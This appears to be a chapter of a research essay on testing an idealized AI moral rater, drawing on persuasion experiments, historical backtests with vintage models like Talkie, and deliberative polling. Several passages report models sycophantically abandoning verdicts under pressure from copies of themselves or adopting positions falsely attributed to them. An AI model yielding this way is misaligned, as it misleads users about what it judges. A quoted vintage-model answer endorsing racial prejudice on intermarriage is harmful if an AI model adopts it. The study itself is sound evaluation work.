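In *Beyond Sycophancy* (July 2026), Wang and Koch gave eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, actual arguments about 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether someone may break a promise to prevent serious harm to others. Each model first placed itself on a scale from 1 to 7, then read an argument for a different position.

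On average, models closed between 30% and 50% of the gap when an argument supported a position one or two steps from their own, but only between 7% and 24% when the position was four or more steps away. Differences in the arguments' persuasiveness, as rated by another model, explained little of this. A rater that firmly favours the nephew might therefore resist Smart's argument mainly because its conclusion is far from the rater's own view, and that distance is no reason to think the argument is bad.

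Wang and Koch also had a model discuss each dilemma with three copies of itself, each assigned a position to argue for. The five more capable models usually kept their first verdict when two copies opposed it and one supported it. Three of these models were more confident then than when every copy agreed with them. When every copy opposed the first verdict, the more capable models abandoned it in 41.5% of trials, and the two weaker models in 91.5%.

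The weaker models' behaviour is clearly bad for a rater, because three copies of one model hardly count as three independent opinions. The stronger models' firmness is harder to interpret. They may have judged the opposing arguments to be poor, or they may have kept their position because they had an ally. Counting changed verdicts can't distinguish these explanations.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reasoning predicts how well its verdict withstands persuasion. They had models reason in four steps and used another model to identify the ethical theory, such as duty or consequences, that dominated each step. They called reasoning stable if it kept to one theory and drifting if it switched. In March 2026, they challenged 20 stable and 20 drifting pieces of reasoning from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5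 72B, using three kinds of persuasion on each. The models changed or modified their verdicts in 88.3% of challenges to drifting reasoning and 68.3% of challenges to stable reasoning.

Arguments that redescribed the case in terms of its consequences accounted for most of the difference. They succeeded 80% of the time against drifting reasoning and 40% of the time against stable reasoning. Appeals to authority worked almost every time against both. The sample is small, and each piece of reasoning appears three times, so the result is less certain than it would be with 120 independent challenges.

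Stability alone is not enough reason to choose a reasoner. A rater that considers only duties will resist arguments about consequences, even good ones. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, Huang and colleagues found that requiring step-by-step reasoning to use a single theory lowered agreement with the benchmarks' answers from 60.8% to 53.4%. Drawing on several theories may make a rater easier to persuade and better at judging.

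### Which arguments should change the verdict?

To measure selective updating, the developer has to know which arguments are good. On factual questions, the developer can use the answer key to tell. In the deathbed promise case, Smart would say his argument should change the rater's mind, and Ross would say it should not. If the developer decides between them, the test only measures whether the rater agrees with the developer.

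The best reply is to start with challenges that Smart and Ross would classify in the same way. Suppose the developer adds a letter in which the friend released the man from his promise. Both philosophers would agree that this removes the main reason for giving the money to the nephew, so a rater that favoured the nephew should reconsider. Suppose instead that the developer claims only that most experts favour the hospital, or argues that the nephew should get the money because he is poor, when in the case he is rich. Both would agree that neither is a good reason to change a verdict. A rater that responds to the letter and ignores the other two challenges has shown some selectivity, and the developer can test for this without deciding who is right about promises.

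Separating factual counterarguments from appeals to values also helps. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) includes two sets of instructions for persuading a model about a moral problem, one limited to facts and research and the other to appeals to the model's values. A developer can check the facts in the first kind of argument without taking a moral position, and can report results for the two kinds separately.

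This reply doesn't cover the central dispute between Smart and Ross. A developer can only hope a rater that handles clear arguments well also handles that dispute well. Hussain and Nielbo's results are a reason for caution, because reasoning made models more selective only where they could work out the answer.

### The order of the arguments

Carlsmith's worry about reading the same books in a different order also applies to this test. If someone who starts with Smart and someone who starts with Ross can each answer all of the other's objections, both verdicts survive criticism. The rater's verdict then depends on which book the developer happened to read first.

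Models show some of this path dependence. Wang and Koch told models that they had previously taken positions the models didn't actually favour. GPT-4o adopted 91% of these positions, but only 17% when the same positions were attributed to another AI. Newer models adopted between 12% and 42%. After the researchers argued for each model's original view, GPT-5.4 still held 27% of the planted positions it had adopted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still held 47%.

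Writing out reasons may make this worse. In Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests, a full worked calculation made Sonnet 4.6 less likely to abandon its answer when the user disputed it, even when the calculation contained an error. So a rater that writes a page defending the nephew may keep its verdict partly because it has written that page.

A model's verdict may depend on the order in which it reads the arguments, a problem that an ideal judge who could consider them all at once wouldn't have. A developer can respond by changing the order. Four arguments have only 24 possible orders, so the developer can try them all, and a random sample will do for longer lists. Each run should start in a new conversation. If the nephew wins in nearly every order, the starting point matters little. If each side wins in about half of them, the developer shouldn't use either verdict as a label.

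### The quality of the opponent

A verdict can survive simply because the opponent argued badly, so a rater that keeps its verdict against one opponent may change it against another. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then showed these arguments to models that had answered correctly. Depending on the model, between 17.5% and 97.3% of correct answers changed. When the researchers collected arguments from several models and used the most effective one for each question, the rate was up to 23.6 percentage points higher than with arguments the model had written itself.

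The remedy is to use many opponents, including people who hold the opposing view. Following Mill's advice, the developer might give the rater Smart's own article along with a model's summary of it. The developer should also keep a list of objections that the rater has answered poorly and return to them. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) describes a system that does this. Each agent records the strongest known arguments against its position and rates its own replies. Opponents then focus on the objections it has answered only partly or not at all, and an agent that overrates its replies risks a penalty.

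But an opponent chosen for its success at changing minds might just be good at persuasion, which can mislead human judges too. Nikeghbal and colleagues tested only arguments for wrong answers, so the ones that changed the most minds were not the soundest.

The developer can detect this by having the same opponent argue each side in a separate conversation. If the opponent can talk the rater out of both the nephew verdict and the hospital verdict, its skill probably explains both changes. If it succeeds only when arguing for the nephew, despite trying equally hard for the hospital, the arguments themselves may explain the change. The rater's own bias could produce the same pattern, so the developer should also run the test on questions with known answers, to see whether the rater is easier to move towards the right answer than away from it.

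### The coherent fanatic

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a Nazi who believes that all Jews should be killed and sincerely accepts that he should be killed too if he turns out to be Jewish. Asking him to imagine himself in his victims' place doesn't change his mind. He is consistent, and he has an answer to every objection because he rejects the values they depend on.

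A rater could treat promises the same way, holding that a person must keep a promise whatever the consequences. The opponent changes the deathbed case so that forty patients will die without the savings, and the rater still judges that the money belongs to the nephew. It answers yes when asked whether it would give the same verdict if it were one of the patients. Further argument doesn't change its verdict, so it passes the stability test with a perfect score.

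Many real fanatics rely on false beliefs about the people they want to harm, and a factual challenge can show that those beliefs are false. This doesn't work on a fanatic who already has the facts. Wright's definition doesn't clearly exclude him either, because whether an objection defeats someone's grounds depends on the standards used to judge it, and the fanatic has his own standards.

The best reply is that the challenge still reveals what the fanatical rater is committed to. The developer could have taken the rater for a sensible defender of promises from its original verdict alone. After the challenge, the developer knows that it would let forty people die so that a rich man could have money he doesn't know about. The rater won't count this against its own view, so someone else will have to make that judgment.

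## Agreement with moral judgments that history later vindicated

History is one source of judgment from outside the rater. In 1688, when most colonists accepted slavery, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a petition against it. They asked their readers whether they would want to be slaves themselves, and cited the rule that people should treat others as they want to be treated. Nearly everyone now thinks the four were right. If the same reasoning leads to a conclusion most people today reject, its success in 1688 is a reason to take that conclusion seriously.

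A developer could try to build a track record for an idealized rater by backtesting it, much as investors test a trading rule on old prices. The rater would be limited to past information and would judge questions whose later history is known. The backtest would show how often the rater's departures from past opinion turned out to be improvements, whereas comparing a rater with present opinion can't show whether it improves on that opinion.

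### Why a current model can't take the test

Asking a current model about slavery would not test the idealizing prompt. Its training text contains two centuries of condemnation, so the model will condemn slavery whether or not the prompt has any effect.

Prompting the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this problem. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted three models, including GPT-4o, to answer as if their knowledge ended on an earlier date. This worked for about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about a later fact and about 70% of questions about words whose meaning had changed, but only 19.2% of questions where a later event influenced the answer indirectly. For example, a model prompted to answer as if it were 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the next Tokyo Olympics. If it answers 2021, it has used information about the pandemic,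 even though the question didn't mention it. Two models trained to reason before answering did better on these indirect questions, succeeding between 48% and 72% of the time.

Better prompts also help. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate the cutoff date and recall a relevant fact from before it. Even with the best prompt for each model, 29% to 41% of the answers to such indirect questions were wrong. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its success rate from 50.5% to 25.1%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events.

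All of these models are now old, but moral questions are probably harder to protect from hindsight than the Olympics question. A model can benefit from hindsight without recalling the date of abolition. Later attitudes affect which facts modern writers mention about enslaved people and which words they avoid, and no cutoff date removes all of this influence.

Newer models can also make the opposite mistake, exaggerating whatever about the past differs most from present norms. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models write as people from particular settings between 1831 and 1930. When they asked GPT-6 Astra for a passage from 1884, a model trained to date prose usually placed it within four years of that date. But the newest models still made female characters too pious, for example, and filled dialogue with unnecessary "thees" and "thous".

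An idealizing prompt could look better than it is if the model misrepresents the past. Suppose a current model plays an ordinary person of 1884 as a crude bigot and an ideal judge of 1884 as a modern liberal. The judge will seem far ahead of its time, but the model has invented the ordinary person's bigotry and given the judge present-day views. Developers cannot easily catch this by reading the output. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) reports that experts found it hard to judge whether passages were plausible for 1914, partly because they had to decide how ethnocentric a plausible writer of the time should be.

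### How to run a proper backtest

The developer needs a model whose training text stops before the outcome. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Owain Evans suggests using such models to test forecasting. For example, a model trained on text up to 2019 could try to predict the course of the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence came in. The same approach could work for moral questions, though scoring the answers would be harder.

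Suppose the training text stops at the end of 1930 and the question is whether a married woman may take a paid job when her husband can support her. In a 1936 Gallup poll, about four in five Americans disapproved. The developer asks the model twice, once plainly and once with the idealizing prompt. If the answer is no when asked plainly and yes with the idealizing prompt, the prompt has moved the verdict from the opinion of the time towards the one most people now hold.

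The backtest has to use the same prompt the developer uses to produce labels today, since results from a different prompt would be weak evidence about those labels. But a prompt written in 2026 can reveal what later generations concluded, as an instruction to "treat men and women as equals" would. Adam Smith described his impartial spectator in 1759, so a specification based on his own words would be safer.

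The developer should also choose the cases before seeing any verdicts, preferably with historians who won't run the test. Otherwise the developer could easily keep only the cases the rater got right. The cases should include questions on which the majority was right, because without them a rater that always contradicted the majority would get a perfect score.

A model can also fail this test because it lacks relevant facts. An ideal judge knows all the non-moral facts, but a model with a 1930 cutoff lacks later findings in genetics. The developer could run the test once with period knowledge alone and once with later scientific findings added to the prompt. If the model errs only in the first run, the cause was probably missing facts. The added findings would have to leave out any sign of how moral opinion changed.

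The most useful score is how often later opinion supports the idealized rater on questions where the rater disagrees with the opinion of the time. Suppose it disagrees on 40 of 200 questions, and later opinion supports it on 30 of those. Its score is then 75%. A score on all 200 questions would mostly measure how often the majority was right, because the rater agreed with the majority on the other 160.

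Only the cases where the plain and idealized versions disagree can show whether idealizing helped. If they disagree on five cases and the idealized version is right on all five, that is fairly strong evidence that it did, because the chance of this result would be 1 in 32 if each version were equally likely to be right. If they never disagree, the idealizing prompt has not changed any of the judgments, however good the score.

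### ProgressGym

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, the first large set of tools for studying moral change with language models. They worried that models trained on present opinion would help entrench its mistakes, and wanted to develop training methods that could learn from past moral progress.

ProgressGym collected 38 gigabytes of text, almost all in English, dating from 1221 to 2022. For each of the nine centuries from the 13th to the 21st, it trained two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, for 18 in total. To compare the models' values, it asked them 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and summarized each model's answers as a list of 19 numbers. Two models count as similar when their lists, treated as vectors, point in similar directions.

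The models stand in for people of each century in three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, a training method sees evidence of people's values century by century and has to keep an AI model's values close to theirs.
- In PG-Predict, it has to bring the AI model close to the values of later centuries, which it hasn't seen yet.
- In PG-Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The researchers also train the stand-in for people on the AI model's output, then check whether its values have moved towards those of later centuries or away from them.

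PG-Predict isn't a moral backtest, because its historical models started out with information about later events. Qiu and colleagues made these models, including the "13th-century" one, by training Llama 3 further on old text after it had already learned from the modern web. The further training may hide the modern information, but there is no reason to think it removes all of it.

The scoring causes a different problem. Leaving aside the sum over time steps, an AI model's score in PG-Predict is

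Σₘ max(k ≥ m) similarity(AI model, century k)

For each century, the formula takes the AI model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. If one model has similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 to three successive centuries, it scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. A model with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.0. Similarity to later values therefore raises the score more, whatever those values are. This is a reasonable way to measure prediction, but it measures moral progress only if later values are better. Because the formula uses century-long steps, a moral mistake that became popular and fell out of favour within the same century also might not show up.

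### Talkie and other vintage models

Vintage language models avoid the problem with Llama 3 because their developers train them from scratch on old text. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest of these models (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

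Levine and colleagues used a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but some later information still got in. The filter can miss a modern introduction to an old book or a wrong date in a library catalogue. An earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

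Leaks of this kind seem to be rare. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) asked the conversational version of Talkie about 1,025 events after its cutoff. It showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them, but gave the right year for none of those. This is only mildly reassuring, since it showed some knowledge of only 53.3% of the events before its cutoff. Luo and colleagues also warn that later social values could leak unnoticed, because detecting them requires prompting for particular answers and judging them. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913 but gave one answer that drew on the 1964 Civil Rights Act. They traced it to a later volume of a series catalogued under the year the series began. One such leak could spoil a backtest question about racial segregation.

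Talkie's later training is a bigger problem. Levine and colleagues first used etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books to teach it to answer questions. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate how well its answers followed instructions, and trained it to prefer the higher-rated ones. Claude wasn't asked to rate Talkie's morals, but a modern judge may also favour answers that sound reasonable to modern readers. Finally, they trained Talkie on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this training inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour anachronistic.

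A developer has to choose between Talkie's base model, which may not follow an instruction as complicated as an idealizing prompt, and a model that has learned from Claude how to respond to one.

Luo and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in TypewriterLM by building its example answers almost entirely from words in old source passages, so that no modern model could write them freely. But modern models still ranked the candidate answers and wrote the questions for one of the two training sets. TypewriterLM also contains less historical knowledge than Talkie.

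Even a perfectly clean cutoff wouldn't make Talkie's answers typical of 1930. The historian Benjamin Breen, in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked it 100 times what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. When asked about the American president, it once named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. Breen also found that modern-sounding prompts produced writing closer to that of the 1920s. An idealizing prompt might therefore seem to improve Talkie's verdict on married women's work merely by moving it from the 1860s to the 1920s. To check for this, the developer could give the plain model a prompt in the same style that doesn't mention any ideal qualities.

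The test that opened this section wouldn't work on Talkie either. Britain and the United States had abolished slavery long before 1931, so Talkie has learned the outcome just as a modern model has. A backtest on slavery would need a cutoff before the abolitionist movement grew in the late 18th century, and much less text survives from then. Evans points out that surviving text also carries a "shadow of the future", because what people preserve depends on what they care about. Later generations had more reason to reprint the Germantown petition than a forgettable defence of the slave trade, so a model trained on what survives may lean slightly towards the side that won.

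Despite these problems, vintage models do provide something that current models can't, namely the kind of prejudice that an idealizing prompt would have to overcome in a fair test. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes small models trained only on Polish text from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question", one of them produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, though this is a single example.

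### The nearest thing to a moral backtest

Nobody appears to have published a moral backtest of an idealized rater. The closest work, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), instead tested whether talking to Talkie would change people's belief that morality has declined. Among 240 participants, those who talked to Talkie came to think less of the morals of people a century ago than those who talked to GPT-5.5 did.

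To prepare the experiment, the researchers collected Talkie's verdicts on 12 moral questions, including married women's work, contraception, the death penalty and interracial marriage. They adapted the questions from old opinion surveys and removed explicitly moral words so that the wording wouldn't suggest a verdict. They also checked that Talkie interpreted each question correctly. For example, Talkie interpreted a woman "ending a pregnancy" as giving birth, so they changed the phrase to "deliberately end a pregnancy". They sampled each verdict 25 times and normally used a response that gave the most common verdict.

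Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers to 10 of the 12 questions. Talkie's answer on interracial marriage was that such marriages are "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This suggests that Talkie reflects many views that most people have since abandoned, at least on questions chosen because they are contested. A backtest needs a plain model like this, because an idealizing prompt can't improve on verdicts that already match present ones.

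It is less clear that Talkie represents the opinion of its time. Eight of the questions came from early Gallup polls, and Talkie's verdict matched the majority on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time. Gallup also only started in 1935, so the polls were taken after Talkie's cutoff, some of them several decades later.

Yakura and colleagues didn't ask Talkie to judge as an ideal observer would, so their results don't show whether idealizing helps. Adding that step would be fairly easy. A developer could also compare Talkie with a model from talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection that has the same design and amount of training but learned from the modern web. If the idealizing prompt improves both models' verdicts about equally, the improvement probably doesn't come from knowing which judgments history later vindicated. However, the modern model may already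 give the modern answer to most questions, which would leave little room for the prompt to improve its verdicts and make the comparison less informative.

### What ten successes would show

Suppose the idealized rater gets ten cases out of ten right. If its true success rate is p, it would do this with probability p¹⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.74. So at 95% confidence, ten successes only rule out failure rates above about 26%. Ruling out a failure rate of 10% or more would take 29 cases without a mistake, and ruling out 5% or more would take 59.

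These numbers hold only if the cases are independent. Slavery, serfdom and racial segregation all involve denying people freedom or equal standing because of their birth, so a rater that gets one right will probably get the others right too. If ten related cases carry only as much information as three independent ones, a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. History has a limited number of great moral changes, so a developer can't solve this just by adding more cases.

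A rater could also get a perfect score by following a very simple rule. In most of the famous examples of moral progress, people extended their concern to a group they had ignored, such as slaves, women, religious minorities or animals. A rater that always favoured wider concern would pass them all without any other moral insight. The rule wouldn't help with the deathbed promise, because the patients on the waiting list and the dead friend both seem to have a claim to concern, and the rule gives no way to decide whose claim is stronger.

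The test therefore needs to include causes that once looked progressive but that people later rejected. Eugenics is a clear example. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia by eight votes to one. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Many socialists, feminists and scientists supported eugenics, often presenting it as kindness to future children. Many of its opponents, including the Catholic Church and the writer G. K. Chesterton, were defending tradition.

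Here is how some simple rules would do on three kinds of case:

| Rule | Slavery in 1750 | Poisoning a rival in 1750 | Forced sterilization in 1927 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with respectable opinion | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Disagree with respectable opinion | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Agree with reformers | Right | No reform proposed | Wrong |

The rule of widening concern doesn't fit neatly into this table, because what it implies about sterilization depends on whom the rater considers. Concern for the people who would be sterilized counts against the practice, but its supporters would have said that they were the ones widening concern, by including future generations.

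Sterilization is a good test case for Talkie in particular because the policy was still respectable at the model's cutoff, and its training text probably contains arguments on both sides. Models with earlier cutoffs could be tested on other reforms. In 1829 reformers in Philadelphia opened a prison that kept inmates in solitary confinement, hoping solitude would lead them to repent. Later in the century, people who considered themselves friends of Native Americans sent Native children to boarding schools that suppressed their languages and customs. A rater that condemned slavery and also identified what was wrong with these reforms would have a much more impressive record than one that only condemned slavery.

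### Bentham and Kant

How good a philosopher's moral record looks depends on which cases we count. Jeremy Bentham judged acts and laws by their effects on everyone's happiness, an approach close to Smart's. Around 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, he wrote that it should not be a crime. In 1789 he argued that what matters about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason. He also opposed slavery and thought there was no good argument in principle against letting women vote.

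Bentham would get an excellent score on a backtest of these cases. But in the 1790s he proposed that a private company should run a national system of workhouses. The company would have been able to seize beggars and make them work, and would have kept poor children as apprentices until they were adults. In unpublished manuscripts, he also defended the use of torture in rare circumstances.

Immanuel Kant's record is just as uneven. In 1785 he wrote that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means, an idea that writers on human rights still rely on. Ten years later he condemned European conquests overseas. But in earlier essays and lectures he had ranked white Europeans above all other races. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he denied women full citizenship and suggested that the law could overlook the killing of a child born outside marriage, because the child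 had entered society illegally. Pauline Kleingeld argued in 2007 that Kant gave up his racial hierarchy in the 1790s, but other scholars doubt this.

Kant's principle about humanity seems to condemn slavery much more clearly than Kant himself did for most of his career, so the principle may have been sound and his application of it poor. Similarly, the specification of an idealized rater may be sound even if the model simulates it poorly. A backtest scores the specification and the model together. A developer needs that combined score before using the labels, but a bad score doesn't show which of the two to fix.

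A good record on one kind of question also doesn't transfer easily to another. Bentham did best when he noticed suffering that other people ignored, but neither side in the deathbed dispute is ignoring the patients. A rater with Bentham's strengths could have a good record on slavery, animals and criminal law and still be wrong about the savings.

### What counts as vindication

If "vindicated" just means "accepted by us", a backtest rewards a rater for sharing present opinion, including its mistakes. A developer running a backtest in 1927 would have taken the answer key from the educated opinion of the time, which might well have counted compulsory sterilization as a moral advance. A rater that opposed it would then have been marked wrong for a correct judgment. Developers today could be making the same mistake about some other question.

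Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes a sceptical theory on which there has been no moral progress. He imagines that a society's values are 26 numbers, each between −1 and +1, which drift at random. One number might represent how much the society values racial equality. People at every point in this random walk will think that their own values are best and that most earlier societies fell short.

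People looking back on values that drifted at random will also seem to see steady improvement. If each random step has variance σ² and we ignore the limits at −1 and +1, the average squared distance between a value now and the same value t steps ago is tσ², which shrinks as t approaches zero. They will therefore see history moving, on average, towards their own values, even though the steps had no preferred direction. PG-Predict measures success by closeness to later values, so it can't distinguish this drift from improvement either.

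Schwitzgebel contrasts the random walk with a theory that values slowly approach the truth. This theory predicts that societies with different starting points will come to share some values and rarely abandon them for long. In principle, researchers could look for this pattern across many cultures and centuries. Finding it would count against the random walk, but it wouldn't show that the shared values are correct. Prosperity or the example of powerful countries might lead societies to the same values even if those values were wrong.

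In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that over the centuries many societies have moved in a liberal direction, towards recognizing people as equals and away from needless violence and coercion. They gave up slavery, judicial torture and wars of conquest, and extended rights to women. Huemer thinks the best explanation is that these liberal values are true, and says random drift wouldn't produce such a consistent direction. He suggests that in each generation some people see past the prejudices of their culture a little better than others, and gradually persuade the rest.

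If Huemer is right, the direction of history is evidence about morality that doesn't depend only on our approving of the result. But trade, education and the decline of farming may instead have made liberal values more useful, and rich liberal countries spread their values partly through their wealth and armies. Even on his account, a developer might reward only a general liberal tendency, because a rater with that tendency would do well on his examples, and so would the simple rule of widening concern.

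Others define progress by how people reach a judgment. An essay in The Philosopher asks how the few opponents of slavery in the ancient world could have been justified before their arguments had won. A natural reply is that they already had good reasons. On this view, to tell whether a judgment was vindicated, we should look at the reasons for it and how people came to accept them.

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Philip Kitcher treats morality as something people developed to solve problems of living together. He takes progress to mean overcoming those problems, so it doesn't require a known end point. A change is progressive if people would agree to it in a conversation where everyone affected took part, used the best available information and tried to understand the others. Slaveholders' defences of slavery fell far short of this standard because the enslaved had no say.

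Under Kitcher's standard, a popular present opinion could be a mistake, so the standard is less circular than asking what we accept. However, we still have to guess what such a conversation would conclude, and our guesses will probably resemble our own opinions. His standard also closely resembles the earlier specification of a panel of informed people. If the developer uses it to choose the right answers, a rater simulating that panel will have an unfair advantage, because the test and the rater have the same design.

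In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson looks for evidence in how particular moral beliefs changed, using the abolition of slavery in Britain and its colonies as her case. She argues that power distorts moral judgment because powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right, and nobody beneath them can safely tell them so. Slaves and their allies helped correct this bias by openly challenging slavery. We can recognize such a correction without first assuming that slavery is wrong, much as we can recognize that a judge with shares in a company shouldn't hear its case.

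Anderson also treats emancipation as an experiment, because both sides had predicted what would happen. Some predictions, such as that freed people would turn to violence, are factual, and a backtest can score them without a moral answer key. Others are harder to separate from values. Sugar production in Jamaica fell after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. A planter would have called the decline a failure, but for the freed people, farming their own land was one of the benefits of emancipation.

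Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), focus on inclusion, the extension of moral standing to more people and to some animals. They argue that people are more willing to include strangers when they feel safe from disease, violence and scarcity, and often less willing when these threats return. Past gains could therefore be lost, and a future developer who treated the latest opinion as the answer key would then count the loss as progress.

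They also describe kinds of moral progress other than inclusion. People sometimes improve by ceasing to condemn harmless things, as when many societies stopped regarding all lending at interest as wicked. Cases like this would make a backtest harder to pass with a simple rule, since the rater would have to relax its standards in some cases and extend its concern in others.

These theories reduce the circularity but don't completely remove it, because each relies on some moral idea, such as equality or the importance of hearing everyone. Slavery looks wrong by all their standards, and the case against it doesn't rest only on the fact that we now reject it. A developer could restrict the backtest to changes like this one, where several theories lead to the same conclusion and at least some of the evidence is factual. But these are also the easiest cases, so a rater's success on them is weaker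 evidence of how well it would judge the questions that still divide people.

### Wrongs that nobody has noticed

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that our society is probably doing something terribly wrong without knowing it. One of his arguments is that nearly every past society committed serious wrongs that most of its members didn't recognize, though they were often as confident as we are. It would be surprising if ours were an exception.

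His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society might be mistaken about who deserves moral concern, what it owes them, which harms count most or what its actions cause, and it has to get all of these right to avoid a catastrophe. If there were ten independent ways to go badly wrong and a society had a 90% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

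We now have free debate, better information and a long list of past mistakes to learn from, which should make us less likely to repeat the old errors. But these advantages don't obviously protect us against new kinds of error, or against errors whose victims can't join the debate, such as animals and future people.

If Williams is right, any answer key drawn from present opinion probably contains some wrong entries. Suppose 5 of 100 entries are wrong. A rater that made no moral mistakes would score 95, while one that shared all of our opinions would score 100, and a developer who picked the higher score would choose the wrong rater. Using only the most secure cases, such as slavery, makes this mistake less likely. But those cases don't include the wrongs Williams has in mind, because nobody has noticed those wrongs.

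Williams recommends that societies put more effort into discovering their own moral mistakes and stay flexible enough to correct them quickly. An idealized rater with a good backtest could suggest where to look. If 75% of its disagreements with past opinion had later been vindicated, its disagreements with present opinion would deserve careful investigation. Even if it did as well on new questions, though, one in four of those disagreements might be wrong.

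## Endorsement by informed people

An idealized rater is supposed to judge as people would if they knew more and thought more carefully. A developer can test this fairly directly by giving real people more information and more time, then checking whether they agree with the rater. The test also works on questions that still divide people, which a backtest can't cover because history hasn't settled them.

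Endorsement also matters because a model trained on the rater's labels will affect many people who had no say in the specification. It seems fair that they should be able to accept its verdicts after hearing the arguments. But informed people can accept a false verdict, so their approval could be a good reason to let a rater influence people's lives and still be weak evidence that the rater is right.

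### Deliberative polls

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it could study the issue properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that brought a representative sample of 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Before seeing any materials, the voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. They then received a booklet with the strongest evidence-based arguments for and against each proposal, which experts with opposing views had checked. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with moderators trained not to reveal their own opinions, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. At the end they filled in the same questionnaire privately. A control group of 844 people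 answered the questions at about the same times without attending.

Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, while Democratic opposition rose from 58% to 75%. The control group hardly changed its views. But the two parties ended up about as far apart on expanding oil and gas production as they had started.

Discussion seems to be essential to the method. When earlier polls tested its parts separately, people who only received information showed little or no change. So a developer who only hands out a fact sheet may learn little about what people would think after real reflection.

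Fishkin and colleagues value the method as a way to clarify what the public wants, and leave it to other theorists to argue that deliberation finds the truth. That caution is sensible, because the Republicans who changed their minds about refugees may have learned something, or they may have grown fond of the Democrats in their group and become reluctant to disagree with them. A private questionnaire removes the pressure to agree in public, but people may still want to think like their new friends.

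### Using the method on a rater

To test a verdict on the deathbed promise, a developer might recruit several hundred people and first ask each one privately who should get the savings. Supporters of Smart and of Ross would each write their own side's case and check the other's for factual mistakes. The participants would discuss the promise in small groups, question philosophers from both sides, and then answer again. A control group would answer at the same times without the discussion.

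Everyone would answer once more several weeks later, because an opinion formed in a friendly group may fade when people go home. But the Dallas participants still voted differently from the control group about a year later.

The developer also has to decide when to show people the rater's verdict. One option is to withhold it until the end, so that it serves as a prediction of which way informed opinion will move. Suppose support for the nephew rises from 45% to 60% after the discussions and stays at 45% in the control group. A rater that sided with the nephew predicted this change, but it had an even chance of doing so by luck. Over 20 unrelated questions, a rater that guessed would have only about a 2% chance of predicting the direction correctly at least 15 times. The direction of change is a better measure than the final majority, because a rater that merely repeated people's initial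 opinions would often match the final majority too.

The other option is to show people the rater's verdict and reasons next to a verdict written by a person, without revealing which is which. The rater can then contribute an argument nobody else has thought of, but it can also persuade people.

Removing labels is not enough to hide whether a verdict came from a person or an AI, because the writing can reveal it. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 153 people answers to moral and practical dilemmas, some written by people and some by two versions of GPT-3.5. Participants identified the source 64% of the time for the older version and 71% for the newer one. Length, typing mistakes and the use of "I" influenced their guesses. They also agreed less often with answers they believed came from AI, whether or not they were right about the source. These models are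 now old, but a developer testing any model could have one editor rewrite all the verdicts in the same style. Asking people to guess the source at the end would show whether they could still tell.

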